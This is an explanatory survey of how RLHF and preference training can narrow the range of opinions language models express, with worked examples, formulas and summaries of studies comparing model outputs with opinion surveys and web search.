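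The same thing could happen in the city deciding about car-free streets. Suppose 55% of residents rank "yes" first and 15% rank "no" first, and both groups rank "yes, with exemptions" second. The other 30% rank "yes, with exemptions" first and "yes" last. Per 100 residents, "yes, with exemptions" then gets 130 points, "yes" gets 110 and "no" gets 60. The view with the highest reward is the first choice of only 30% of residents, so preference training can override a majority as well as a minority.

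### The winner depends on the alternatives

If the voters had never seen green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Green is nobody's favourite, but red beats it by a wider margin than blue does, so including green helps red. In practice, some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, and each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. If red and blue appear equally often, red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses people compare.

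Pretraining also influences rewards through the responses that annotators compare. Language models write most of these responses, so a response's reward depends on what those models tend to produce. Halpern and colleagues point out that models often phrase the same answer in many ways. Standard reward training treats each paraphrase as a separate alternative, so adding paraphrases of one answer can change which of two other answers ranks higher.

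Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue wins two of these, red one and green none, so blue now comes first. However, this method trains the reward model on a 60/40 split as if it were 100/0.

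Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each pair has only one label. But the majority on each pair is then a single person's choice, and a randomly chosen voter from the colour example would prefer red to blue 40% of the time.

No set of rewards can represent a Condorcet cycle, such as the one among the three city councillors. Each option there beats another by two votes to one, so its reward would have to be higher than the other's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but they have to add up to zero because the cycle ends at the option where it started. The best fit gives all three options the same reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that random variation in training would then give one of them a slightly higher reward, and the model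 would come to favour it for no good reason.

Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the three people who prefer blue pretended to like green more than red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport preferences, though annotators would need some idea of how others were voting to do it well.

Real reward models only roughly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They are trained on limited data and must score responses that nobody has compared, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Reward training is therefore best understood as approximating the Borda count.

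### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

The last step of RLHF penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is there because reward models are unreliable for unusual text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as changing the model enough to improve its behaviour while staying within the range where the reward can be trusted.

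For two responses, let q be the preferred one's probability in the starting model, p its probability after training, and Δ the gap in reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

$$p\,\Delta - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer coffee. The first term on the right is then zero and Δ is 0.405. With a penalty weight of 1, p is 60%, the same as the annotators' split. With a weight of 0.1, the right side is 4.05 and p is 98.3%, so the model suggests tea less than 2% of the time even though 40% of annotators prefer it.

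The penalty weight β changes the annotators' shares in the same way that temperature changes a model's probabilities. It raises 0.6 and 0.4 to the power 1/β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. But training changes the model itself, so sampling at a temperature of 1 no longer restores the original split.

With more than two responses, the solution takes the form given in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026):

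$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability for response y, and π*(y) is the probability after training. The formula weighs the majority view in the text against the majority view among annotators. In the city where opponents of car-free streets write most of the text, a model that matches the text says "no" 78% of the time. Suppose representative residents then compare its answers, and each answer's reward is the logarithm of its share of support. Then 55/(55 + 30) = 65% of residents choose "yes" over "yes, with exemptions".

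| Penalty weight | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14% | 8% | 78% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 36% | 11% | 53% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 10% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.45 |

As the penalty gets lighter, the model first moves closer to the residents and then overshoots, until it always answers yes. No penalty weight produces the residents' actual shares.

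Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. Without any penalty, even a 51/49 split leads a perfectly trained model to give the majority's response every time. They also prove that a model trained with the standard penalty doesn't generally reproduce the annotators' preferences, because the penalty carries over the starting model's leanings. This happens even if the reward model captures those preferences exactly, so more or better annotations would not fix it.

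The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which in theory makes the model's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. Under the simplest version, one of the two models tested, OPT-1.3B, began to produce unnatural text. Its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a bonus for variety encourages those too. A version that applied the bonus only to text resembling natural language reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These improvements are measured against the reward model, not against people's preferences.

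Xiao and colleagues want the model to match annotators' preferences only on questions of opinion or taste, not on questions with a single correct answer.

Some of the splits that training magnifies may not reflect opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having a stable view. In their analysis of preference data, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed, in 18.6% of cases, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful. Training with a light penalty would turn a narrow lead for either judgement into near-certainty, whichever annotators the developer kept.

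### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Annotators may also favour responses that sound familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this typicality bias and describes it as a cause of mode collapse that comes from the data, independent of the training method.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose annotators find three answers equally good, but typical text earns a bonus of α times the logarithm of its probability in the starting model. Putting that bonus into the formula for the trained model gives

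$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If α and β are both 0.1, training squares the starting probabilities. A model that began by expressing three views 55%, 30% and 15% of the time ends up expressing them 73%, 22% and 5% of the time, the same effect as halving its temperature. The most common view gains even though the annotators in this example have no preference among the views themselves. It is less clear how often this happens with opinions, since people may like familiar wording without liking familiar views.

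In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single typical joke no longer satisfies the request, so the model has to produce less typical ones as well.

Later results suggest that much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model to list all the answers it could. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. These tests measured variety, not whether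 the stated probabilities match how many people hold each view.

### When people accept more than one response

Asking annotators to pick the best response can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses from different language models and marked each response as acceptable or not. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

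For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two participants accepted at least two of the responses. A format that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. The response in the third position won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses. Their written reasons are better evidence that the discarded responses expressed coherent local perspectives.

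Chua and colleagues also did not train a model on these judgements. A reward model might give two widely accepted responses almost the same score, in which case a heavy penalty would preserve both. The lower-scoring response disappears if developers keep only the higher-scoring one, or if a light penalty magnifies the small gap between them. Still, the study identifies a limit of pairwise data, which is that an annotator who must choose between two good responses cannot record that both are fine.

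### How badly does RLHF serve people who disagree?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether RLHF at least gives people good responses on average. They assume each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the value they could have had.

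Their results depend on how closely people's choices follow their values, which κ will stand for here. With κ at 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks a response worth 0.2 more than another in only 73%. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 when κ is 5. The comparisons simply don't contain enough information about how much people care. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that works with win rates directly instead of reducing them to one reward, achieves this limit.

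RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, roughly twice the limit. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ or even be unbounded, depending on how developers choose the comparison pairs.

In the reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. In a representative case, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion roughly proportional to κB, where B limits how much the two sets of responses differ on a logarithmic scale. If no response is more than ten times as common in one set as in the other, B is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. When the two sets match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best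 possible distortion.

The two papers' theorems are compatible, but the papers differ on which conditions are realistic. A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses should have little mismatch, while one who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses could have a lot. According to the reply's plain-language summary, RLHF "does not usually break down" just because people differ. That is a reasonable claim about average value, but it doesn't establish whether RLHF treats minorities well.

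A model may have to ignore a minority to achieve a high average value. If 60% of people value only coffee and 40% value only tea, a model that always suggests coffee achieves an average value of 0.60, while one that suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time achieves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The model that always suggests coffee is perfect by Gölz and colleagues' standard, with a distortion of 1, but has collapsed by Xiao and colleagues' standard.

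Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to the groups within it. They simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and trained on one comparison per person. Nash learning, which has the best worst-case guarantee for the population's average, left the worst-served group with an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the mix of coffees best suited to that group would have given its members 28% more value. Letting the mix vary between groups reduced this to 1.08.

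## Do models reproduce the spread of opinion found in surveys?

If preference training turns small leads into near-certainty, an assistant's answers should vary less than people's do. Opinion surveys can test this because they record how many people choose each answer to a fixed question. Researchers put the same question to a model, estimate how often it gives each answer, and measure how far those shares are from the survey's. The result depends heavily on how they estimate the model's shares, because many assistants give nearly the same answer every time but can estimate fairly well how a population divides.

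### Three ways to read a model's answers

The quickest method uses option probabilities. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and D, asks the model for a letter, and rescales its probabilities for those four letters to add up to 1.

Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, often after telling it what kind of person to answer as, and count the answers. If the answers are free text, a person or another model has to match each one to an option.

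Researchers can also ask a model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option. An assistant that always says yes to car-free streets might still estimate the residents' split exactly, so it would look perfect by this method despite looking badly biased by the first two.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to simulate a biased coin and found that different ways of measuring a model's distribution can give very different results. The prompt stated the probability of heads, but the probability that the models assigned to the letter H was often far from it. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probability.

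How closely GPT-4 matched people's opinions also depended on the method used. Across questions about US politics, world affairs and interest in particular books, its estimates of how people answered had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the actual answers. The distance was 0.278 when it wrote 30 answers in a row and 0.550 when its option probabilities were used. Assuming that people divide evenly among the options gives 0.363, so the first two methods did better than an uninformed guess and the third did worse. Writing 30 answers was at a disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

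Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options, although many survey options form a scale. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers one step lower has a total variation distance of 1, and so does a model that always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps the answers would have to move, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

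### The first survey tests

Later work followed the approach of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The study measured the probabilities that nine models gave to the answer options of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of US adults. It then compared them with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to those of the whole public than any model's were.

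OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early model trained with RLHF, typically assigned a probability above 99% to one answer to a survey question. On contentious topics, it showed majority-viewpoint bias within groups, as its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the RLHF model scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives. OpenAI's older base model, davinci, scored 0.774 and 0.773. The RLHF model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from both than the base model was. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

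*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to one of Anthropic's assistants, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. The assistant's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy.

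Asking the model how someone from Russia would respond shifted its answers too far. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when answering for a Russian. It then gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose. Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians either.

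### Base models and assistants compared

These early tests left open whether assistants lack information about public opinion or just don't show it in their answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* tests this by giving both tasks to the same models. It used 59 four-option economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey and three open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models answered for the general public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, upper-income people, and Protestants.

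In one task, the models answered as individual participants. They replied in their own words without seeing the options, and another language model matched each reply to an option. In the other task, they saw the options and estimated the percentage of people who chose each. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers. An even split among the options would score 0.271.

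| Model | Base, answering as individuals | Post-trained, answering as individuals | Base, estimating | Post-trained, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When answering as individuals, the base versions came closer to people's answers than the post-trained versions did in every comparison, but they still weren't close. On this measure, they did better than an even split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On the Wasserstein distance, however, they did so in 20 of 21, which means their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. Measured by word pairs, the post-trained versions' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base versions' replies were, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5.

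The post-trained versions were generally better at estimating, except for the smallest model. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest error, at 0.142.

Differences between groups were about 70% as large in the base models' answers as in reality, but about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. Concentrated answers alone could produce such exaggeration. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, halving the temperature would change these figures to 69% and 31%, widening the gap from 20 to 38 percentage points. If 90% and 70% supported it, the same change would give 99% and 84%, and the gap would shrink. A model that concentrates its answers can therefore exaggerate disagreement between groups on opposite sides while understating it between groups that lean the same way.

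The paper suggests another explanation, in which post-training gives the model a single assistant character, and this character then plays the Democrat or the Protestant. The experiment can't distinguish this from a loss of variety. It also covers only three pairs of models and one subject, and the model that sorted the replies agreed only moderately with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66). But base models were also better at answering as individuals when the researchers used option probabilities.

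### When a model's answers contradict its estimates

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, checked whether models' answers match their own estimates of public opinion. They told three open assistants to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. They then compared the option to which each model gave the highest probability with the option it estimated to be most common in that place. On average, the two differed for 37% of questions. A model might estimate that "agree" is a country's most common answer, then pick "disagree" when answering as someone from that country.

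The estimates were not clearly better than the models' direct answers at identifying the most common answer. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the estimates got 0.77 to 0.81 and the direct answers got 0.75 to 0.81. But the estimates came closer than the option probabilities to the spread of people's answers. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the estimates and 0.17 to 0.51 for the option probabilities. A flat estimate can put two options within a point or two of each other, so some of the 37% may be near-ties.

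Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with a weight that keeps the model's own top answer first. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised the agreement between the reported top answer and the model's actual one from 71.6% to 95.6%, but increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The averaging gives researchers a fairer description of the model without changing how it answers.

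Repeated answers show a similar gap. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions for 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology. For each question and combination, they collected answers from 20 simulated individuals and separately asked the model to estimate how the group's answers would be distributed. The estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of cases. The 20 simulated individuals often all gave the same answer. When a real group was close to unanimous, the individual answers could be more accurate, because the estimates spread opinion slightly too widely.

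### How much variety do simulated respondents lose?

Some researchers and companies now use models in place of survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. They give the model a description of a person, with details such as age, job and religion, and have it answer as that person. If the simulated people agree more than real people do, the results understate minority opinions or miss them entirely.

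Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found that simulated survey answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 varied much less than real ones. They described 2,012 real respondents from Singapore to the model, using 14 traits each, and had it answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics 30 times per person. On average, the simulated answers had 24% of the standard deviation of the real ones. The paper also calls this measure variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so simulated answers with 24% of the real standard deviation on a question have only about 6% of the real variance.

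The simulated answers lost more variation on some questions than on others. On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. Seven of these were about wrongs such as theft and terrorism, on which most people agree, and some of the variation in the real answers to those seven may come from careless answering. On the question about homosexuality, a contested issue in Singapore, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the real ones.

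The model sometimes overstated a minority view. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real respondents averaged 0.52 on whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, so most disagreed, while the simulated respondents averaged 1.76. A loss of variety can therefore hide the majority view as well as minority views.

Some loss is normal for any method that predicts answers from a description. If Y is a person's answer on a numerical scale and X is the description, then

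$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between people with different descriptions, and the second is the variance among people who share one. A predictor that gives everyone the average answer for their description keeps only the first term. If descriptions account for 10% of the variance, the standard deviation of its predictions is √0.10, or 32%, of the real one. A simulated survey should keep both terms, since two Singaporeans of the same age, job and religion often disagree. GPT-5.4 made 30 attempts per person at a temperature of 1, so its answers could have shown that disagreement.

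*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a Mandarin-language survey of political attitudes in Taiwan. Three open language models kept 85%, 84% and 67% of the standard deviation across 14 questions, compared with 72% for a random forest, a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees.

Their task was much easier than GPT-5.4's, because the prompts included each person's answers to 28 other questions and the population's percentages for the questions to be predicted. Wrong guesses also add variety, and the extra variety here did not make the predictions more accurate. The random forest, trained on other respondents' answers, was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% to 52.1% for the language models.

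*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports large differences between models given the same task. Three commercial models predicted two vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six traits. The statistical benchmark was an ordered logit, a regression model for answers on an ordered scale. To put the results of all three studies on the same scale, the table gives the square roots of Huang and Lee's variances.

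| Survey | Predictor | Share of people's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 27 questions | GPT-5.4 | 24% |
| Taiwan, 14 questions | gpt-oss 120B | 85% |
| Taiwan, 14 questions | Qwen3.5 27B | 84% |
| Taiwan, 14 questions | Gemma 3 27B | 67% |
| Taiwan, 14 questions | Random forest | 72% |
| US, vaccine safety / federal oversight | GPT-5.4-mini | 51% / 49% |
| US, vaccine safety / federal oversight | Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 87% |
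| US, vaccine safety / federal oversight | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 128% / 84% |
| US, vaccine safety / federal oversight | Ordered logit | 84% / 91% |

Models often lose variety, but not always, and a figure near 100% doesn't mean that a model has reproduced public opinion. Claude's predictions about vaccine safety varied more than people's answers because it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. Gemini had a figure of 95%, but it put only 1% of people in the neutral category, which 26% had chosen.

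A simulation can match the survey percentages on every question and still be full of simulated people whose combinations of opinions no real person holds. Suppose half of a city's residents want both car-free streets and more cycle lanes, and the other half want neither. A simulation in which half want only car-free streets and half want only more cycle lanes gets both percentages right, but none of its simulated residents has the same pair of views as a real one.

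*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real and simulated respondents on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. It measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one, on a scale where another sample of real people would score 1. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, while a baseline that drew each answer independently from the real percentages scored 1.16. The baseline had the advantage of access to the real answers, but even after the language models' answers were corrected to match the real percentages, they scored 1.13 to 1.15, compared with 1.04 for a statistical model that captured how pairs of answers go together.

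### How well do the newest models estimate opinion?

Estimates seem to be improving. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on European surveys. The prompt gave the national result for a question, and the models estimated the answers of a group within that country, such as an age band. They got the direction right for 79% to 83% of the 382 differences between group and national results that were too large to be sampling noise, counting an estimate equal to the national result as half right.

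On 2,145 newer survey results, the models' estimates were an average distance of 0.037 to 0.039 from the published figures. Using the national figure for every group would have given an average distance of 0.051. The models therefore had about a quarter less error than this baseline, and most of their apparent accuracy came from the national figure in the prompt. Imam's company sells a competing model, which did slightly worse than Claude on these results.

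Imam's study does not test whether the new models' ordinary answers vary as much as people's. It is also hard to tell whether the difference between base models and assistants persists in the strongest systems, because their developers do not release the base versions.

### Do wording and format explain the results?

A serious objection to survey tests is that they may measure a model's response to the format of a question instead of any consistent opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that all of them favoured or avoided certain positions and letters, especially the letter A. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always picks A appears to answer "yes" every time if A stands for "yes", but appears evenly split if the researcher averages its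 answers over both orders of the options.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer choices, base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, regardless of how people had answered. Such a model will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. *Speak vs. Know* estimated that, among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second most similar opinions to an OLMo model's, even though the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. The likely reason is that Mongolians' answers were close to an even split.

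Findings about which group a model represents are therefore the least certain. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the options and changed the prompts, so the results don't depend on one particular order. But these checks don't remove the advantage a base model gets over a more decisive assistant by spreading its probability more evenly across the options.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, however, flat answers can't fully explain the base models' results. A model that answered evenly for everyone would show no differences between groups, but these models' differences followed the real pattern, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. The objection also doesn't apply to the post-trained models' loss of variety, because they answered in free text, with no letters to favour and no list to choose from. It doesn't apply to the finding that they exaggerate group differences either,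 at least for those three models.

The 37% mismatch in *Speak vs. Know* is more open to doubt because it depends on the probabilities of option letters, and a preference for certain letters could account for part of it. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) shows how large such effects can be in older models. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, changing the option order had an effect of 45.8 on the study's scale, compared with about 12 for adding typing errors. But the broader finding that assistants estimate opinion better than they reproduce it does not depend only on letter probabilities. Gong and colleagues found it with repeated answers, and *Emulate or Estimate?* found it with free text.

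Wording also affects how much variety a model shows. Huang and Lee moved party identification to different places in the description and switched between casual and formal prompts. Averaged over those positions, formal prompts made Claude's predictions about federal oversight agree better with individuals' answers, but moved the overall distribution of predictions further from the real one. The other two models did not show this pattern. A measurement of lost variety therefore applies to a particular model and prompt. The mismatch between simulated and real people is more robust. It persisted in all six models when Kumagae and Kaneko varied the instructions, the format of the descriptions and the order of the questions.

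Forced choice is harder to rule out. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) points out that the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many researchers have given to models, has 62 statements and no neutral option. A model that would otherwise say "it depends" has to agree or disagree. Adding a neutral option may not be enough, since the three models in the vaccine study had one and hardly used it. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, even models whose training encouraged them not to take sides refused as little as 1% to 2% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the same models might behave differently in open-ended conversation, where they can explain several positions instead of choosing one.

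## Do models leave viewpoints out of their written answers?

Survey tests make a model choose one option, but an assistant asked about gun control usually writes several paragraphs, which could describe every common view. These answers leave out most of those views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their own views. On average, a model covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question.

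Other researchers have counted the claims in models' answers or measured how similar the answers are. Both measures can change even when the viewpoints don't, so they need to be interpreted more carefully.

### Counting claims and comparing texts

Researchers count the distinct claims in a set of answers by splitting each answer into single claims, usually with a language model, and grouping those that mean the same thing. Two claims belong in the same group if each follows from the other. For example, "Car-free streets reduce air pollution" and "Air pollution falls when streets go car-free" belong together. "Car-free streets reduce air pollution and noise" doesn't belong with them, because it implies both claims but doesn't follow from them.

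Simply counting the groups would give a claim made once the same weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use a measure that ecologists apply to species, called Hill–Shannon diversity:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

p_i is the share of all claims that fall in group i. If every group is equally common, D equals the number of groups. For three groups, D is 2.65 when the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, and 1.48 when they are 90%, 5% and 5%.

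Comparing whole texts takes less work. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers can also count the words or strings of letters that two texts share.

Texts with similar wording may express opposite views. "The city should close its centre to cars" and "The city should not close its centre to cars" differ only by the word "not". "Cars make downtown miserable, so ban them" agrees with the first sentence but shares only the word "cars" with it. Embeddings are meant to capture meaning, but wording also affects them.

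Automatic counts of viewpoints can be too high. In *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, models overestimated how many distinct opinions a passage contained. A model that counts two phrasings of one opinion as two opinions makes an answer look more varied than it is. Wu and Bodhwani add that the perspectives a model lists should be ones that people actually support or consider defensible, so breadth alone is not enough.

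### How models compare with a web search

In a study led by the University of Copenhagen, Wright and colleagues compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 with Google search. They chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech, and historical events and public figures in 12 countries. For each topic, they gave every model the same 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. The models produced 1.7 million responses, which another model split into 70 million claims. The search baseline was the claims in up to 40 top results for each topic.

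Larger samples contain more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each captured about the same estimated proportion of what its source would eventually produce. They couldn't fully do this for the search results, which were less complete, so the comparison probably understates their variety.

In three of the four model families, all but Alibaba's Qwen, newer models generally made a wider range of claims. The largest single jumps were in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest diversity score of any model, at 2,621, but the search results scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher. GPT-5 was therefore about 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) confuses the two percentages and describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied. The study covers no models from 2026,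 so the gap may have changed since.

Most models were much further behind. They averaged about 940 when answering only from their training, and about 1,600 when they also had passages from web pages to draw on (retrieval-augmented generation). Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorise more, but the measure also counts false claims, so small models' errors could explain part of the difference.

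The study gives better evidence about the range of information than about the range of opinion. A topic with thousands of distinct claims has far fewer viewpoints, and two answers could cite different facts for the same conclusion. The study also compares 200 answers with up to 40 web pages, and few people read that many of either. A person who reads one answer might still see more claims than someone who opens the first search result.

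One result comes closer to showing whose views are missing. For topics specific to eight countries, the study compared models' English answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English article significantly more for five countries and did not significantly favour the local one for any. Someone who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the account written for English speakers.

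### Do people find their own view in the answer?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked each participant three of 60 questions on politics, religion, work, family and other value-laden subjects. Participants wrote down their own view, then rated how well each model's response represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on whether they agreed with statements that other participants had written.

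The researchers used those votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, without having a language model decide which opinions were the same. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the group's average rating was at least 4. For a question with a set of viewpoints W, the two scores are

$$C = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{y\in W} c_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_w = \sum_{y\in W} s_y\, c_y$$

where c_y is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint y and 0 if it doesn't, and s_y is the share of participants who hold it. On whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6 = 0.33 on the first measure and 0.66 on the second.

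| What the answers cover | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| One viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
| The largest viewpoint only | – | 0.52 |
| Everything that at least one model covers | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models covered more than one viewpoint on average, but all except DeepSeek V3 scored below 0.52, the score for covering only the largest group on every question. Models therefore often fail to satisfy the majority, as well as leaving out other views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make a high average harder to reach.

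Each question had about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on only about three people's ratings. The threshold also affects the scores, since an answer that mentions someone's view briefly might get a 3 and count as leaving it out. The models' ranking stayed stable when the threshold changed, but it varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions and worst on the others when viewpoints were weighted by how many people held them.

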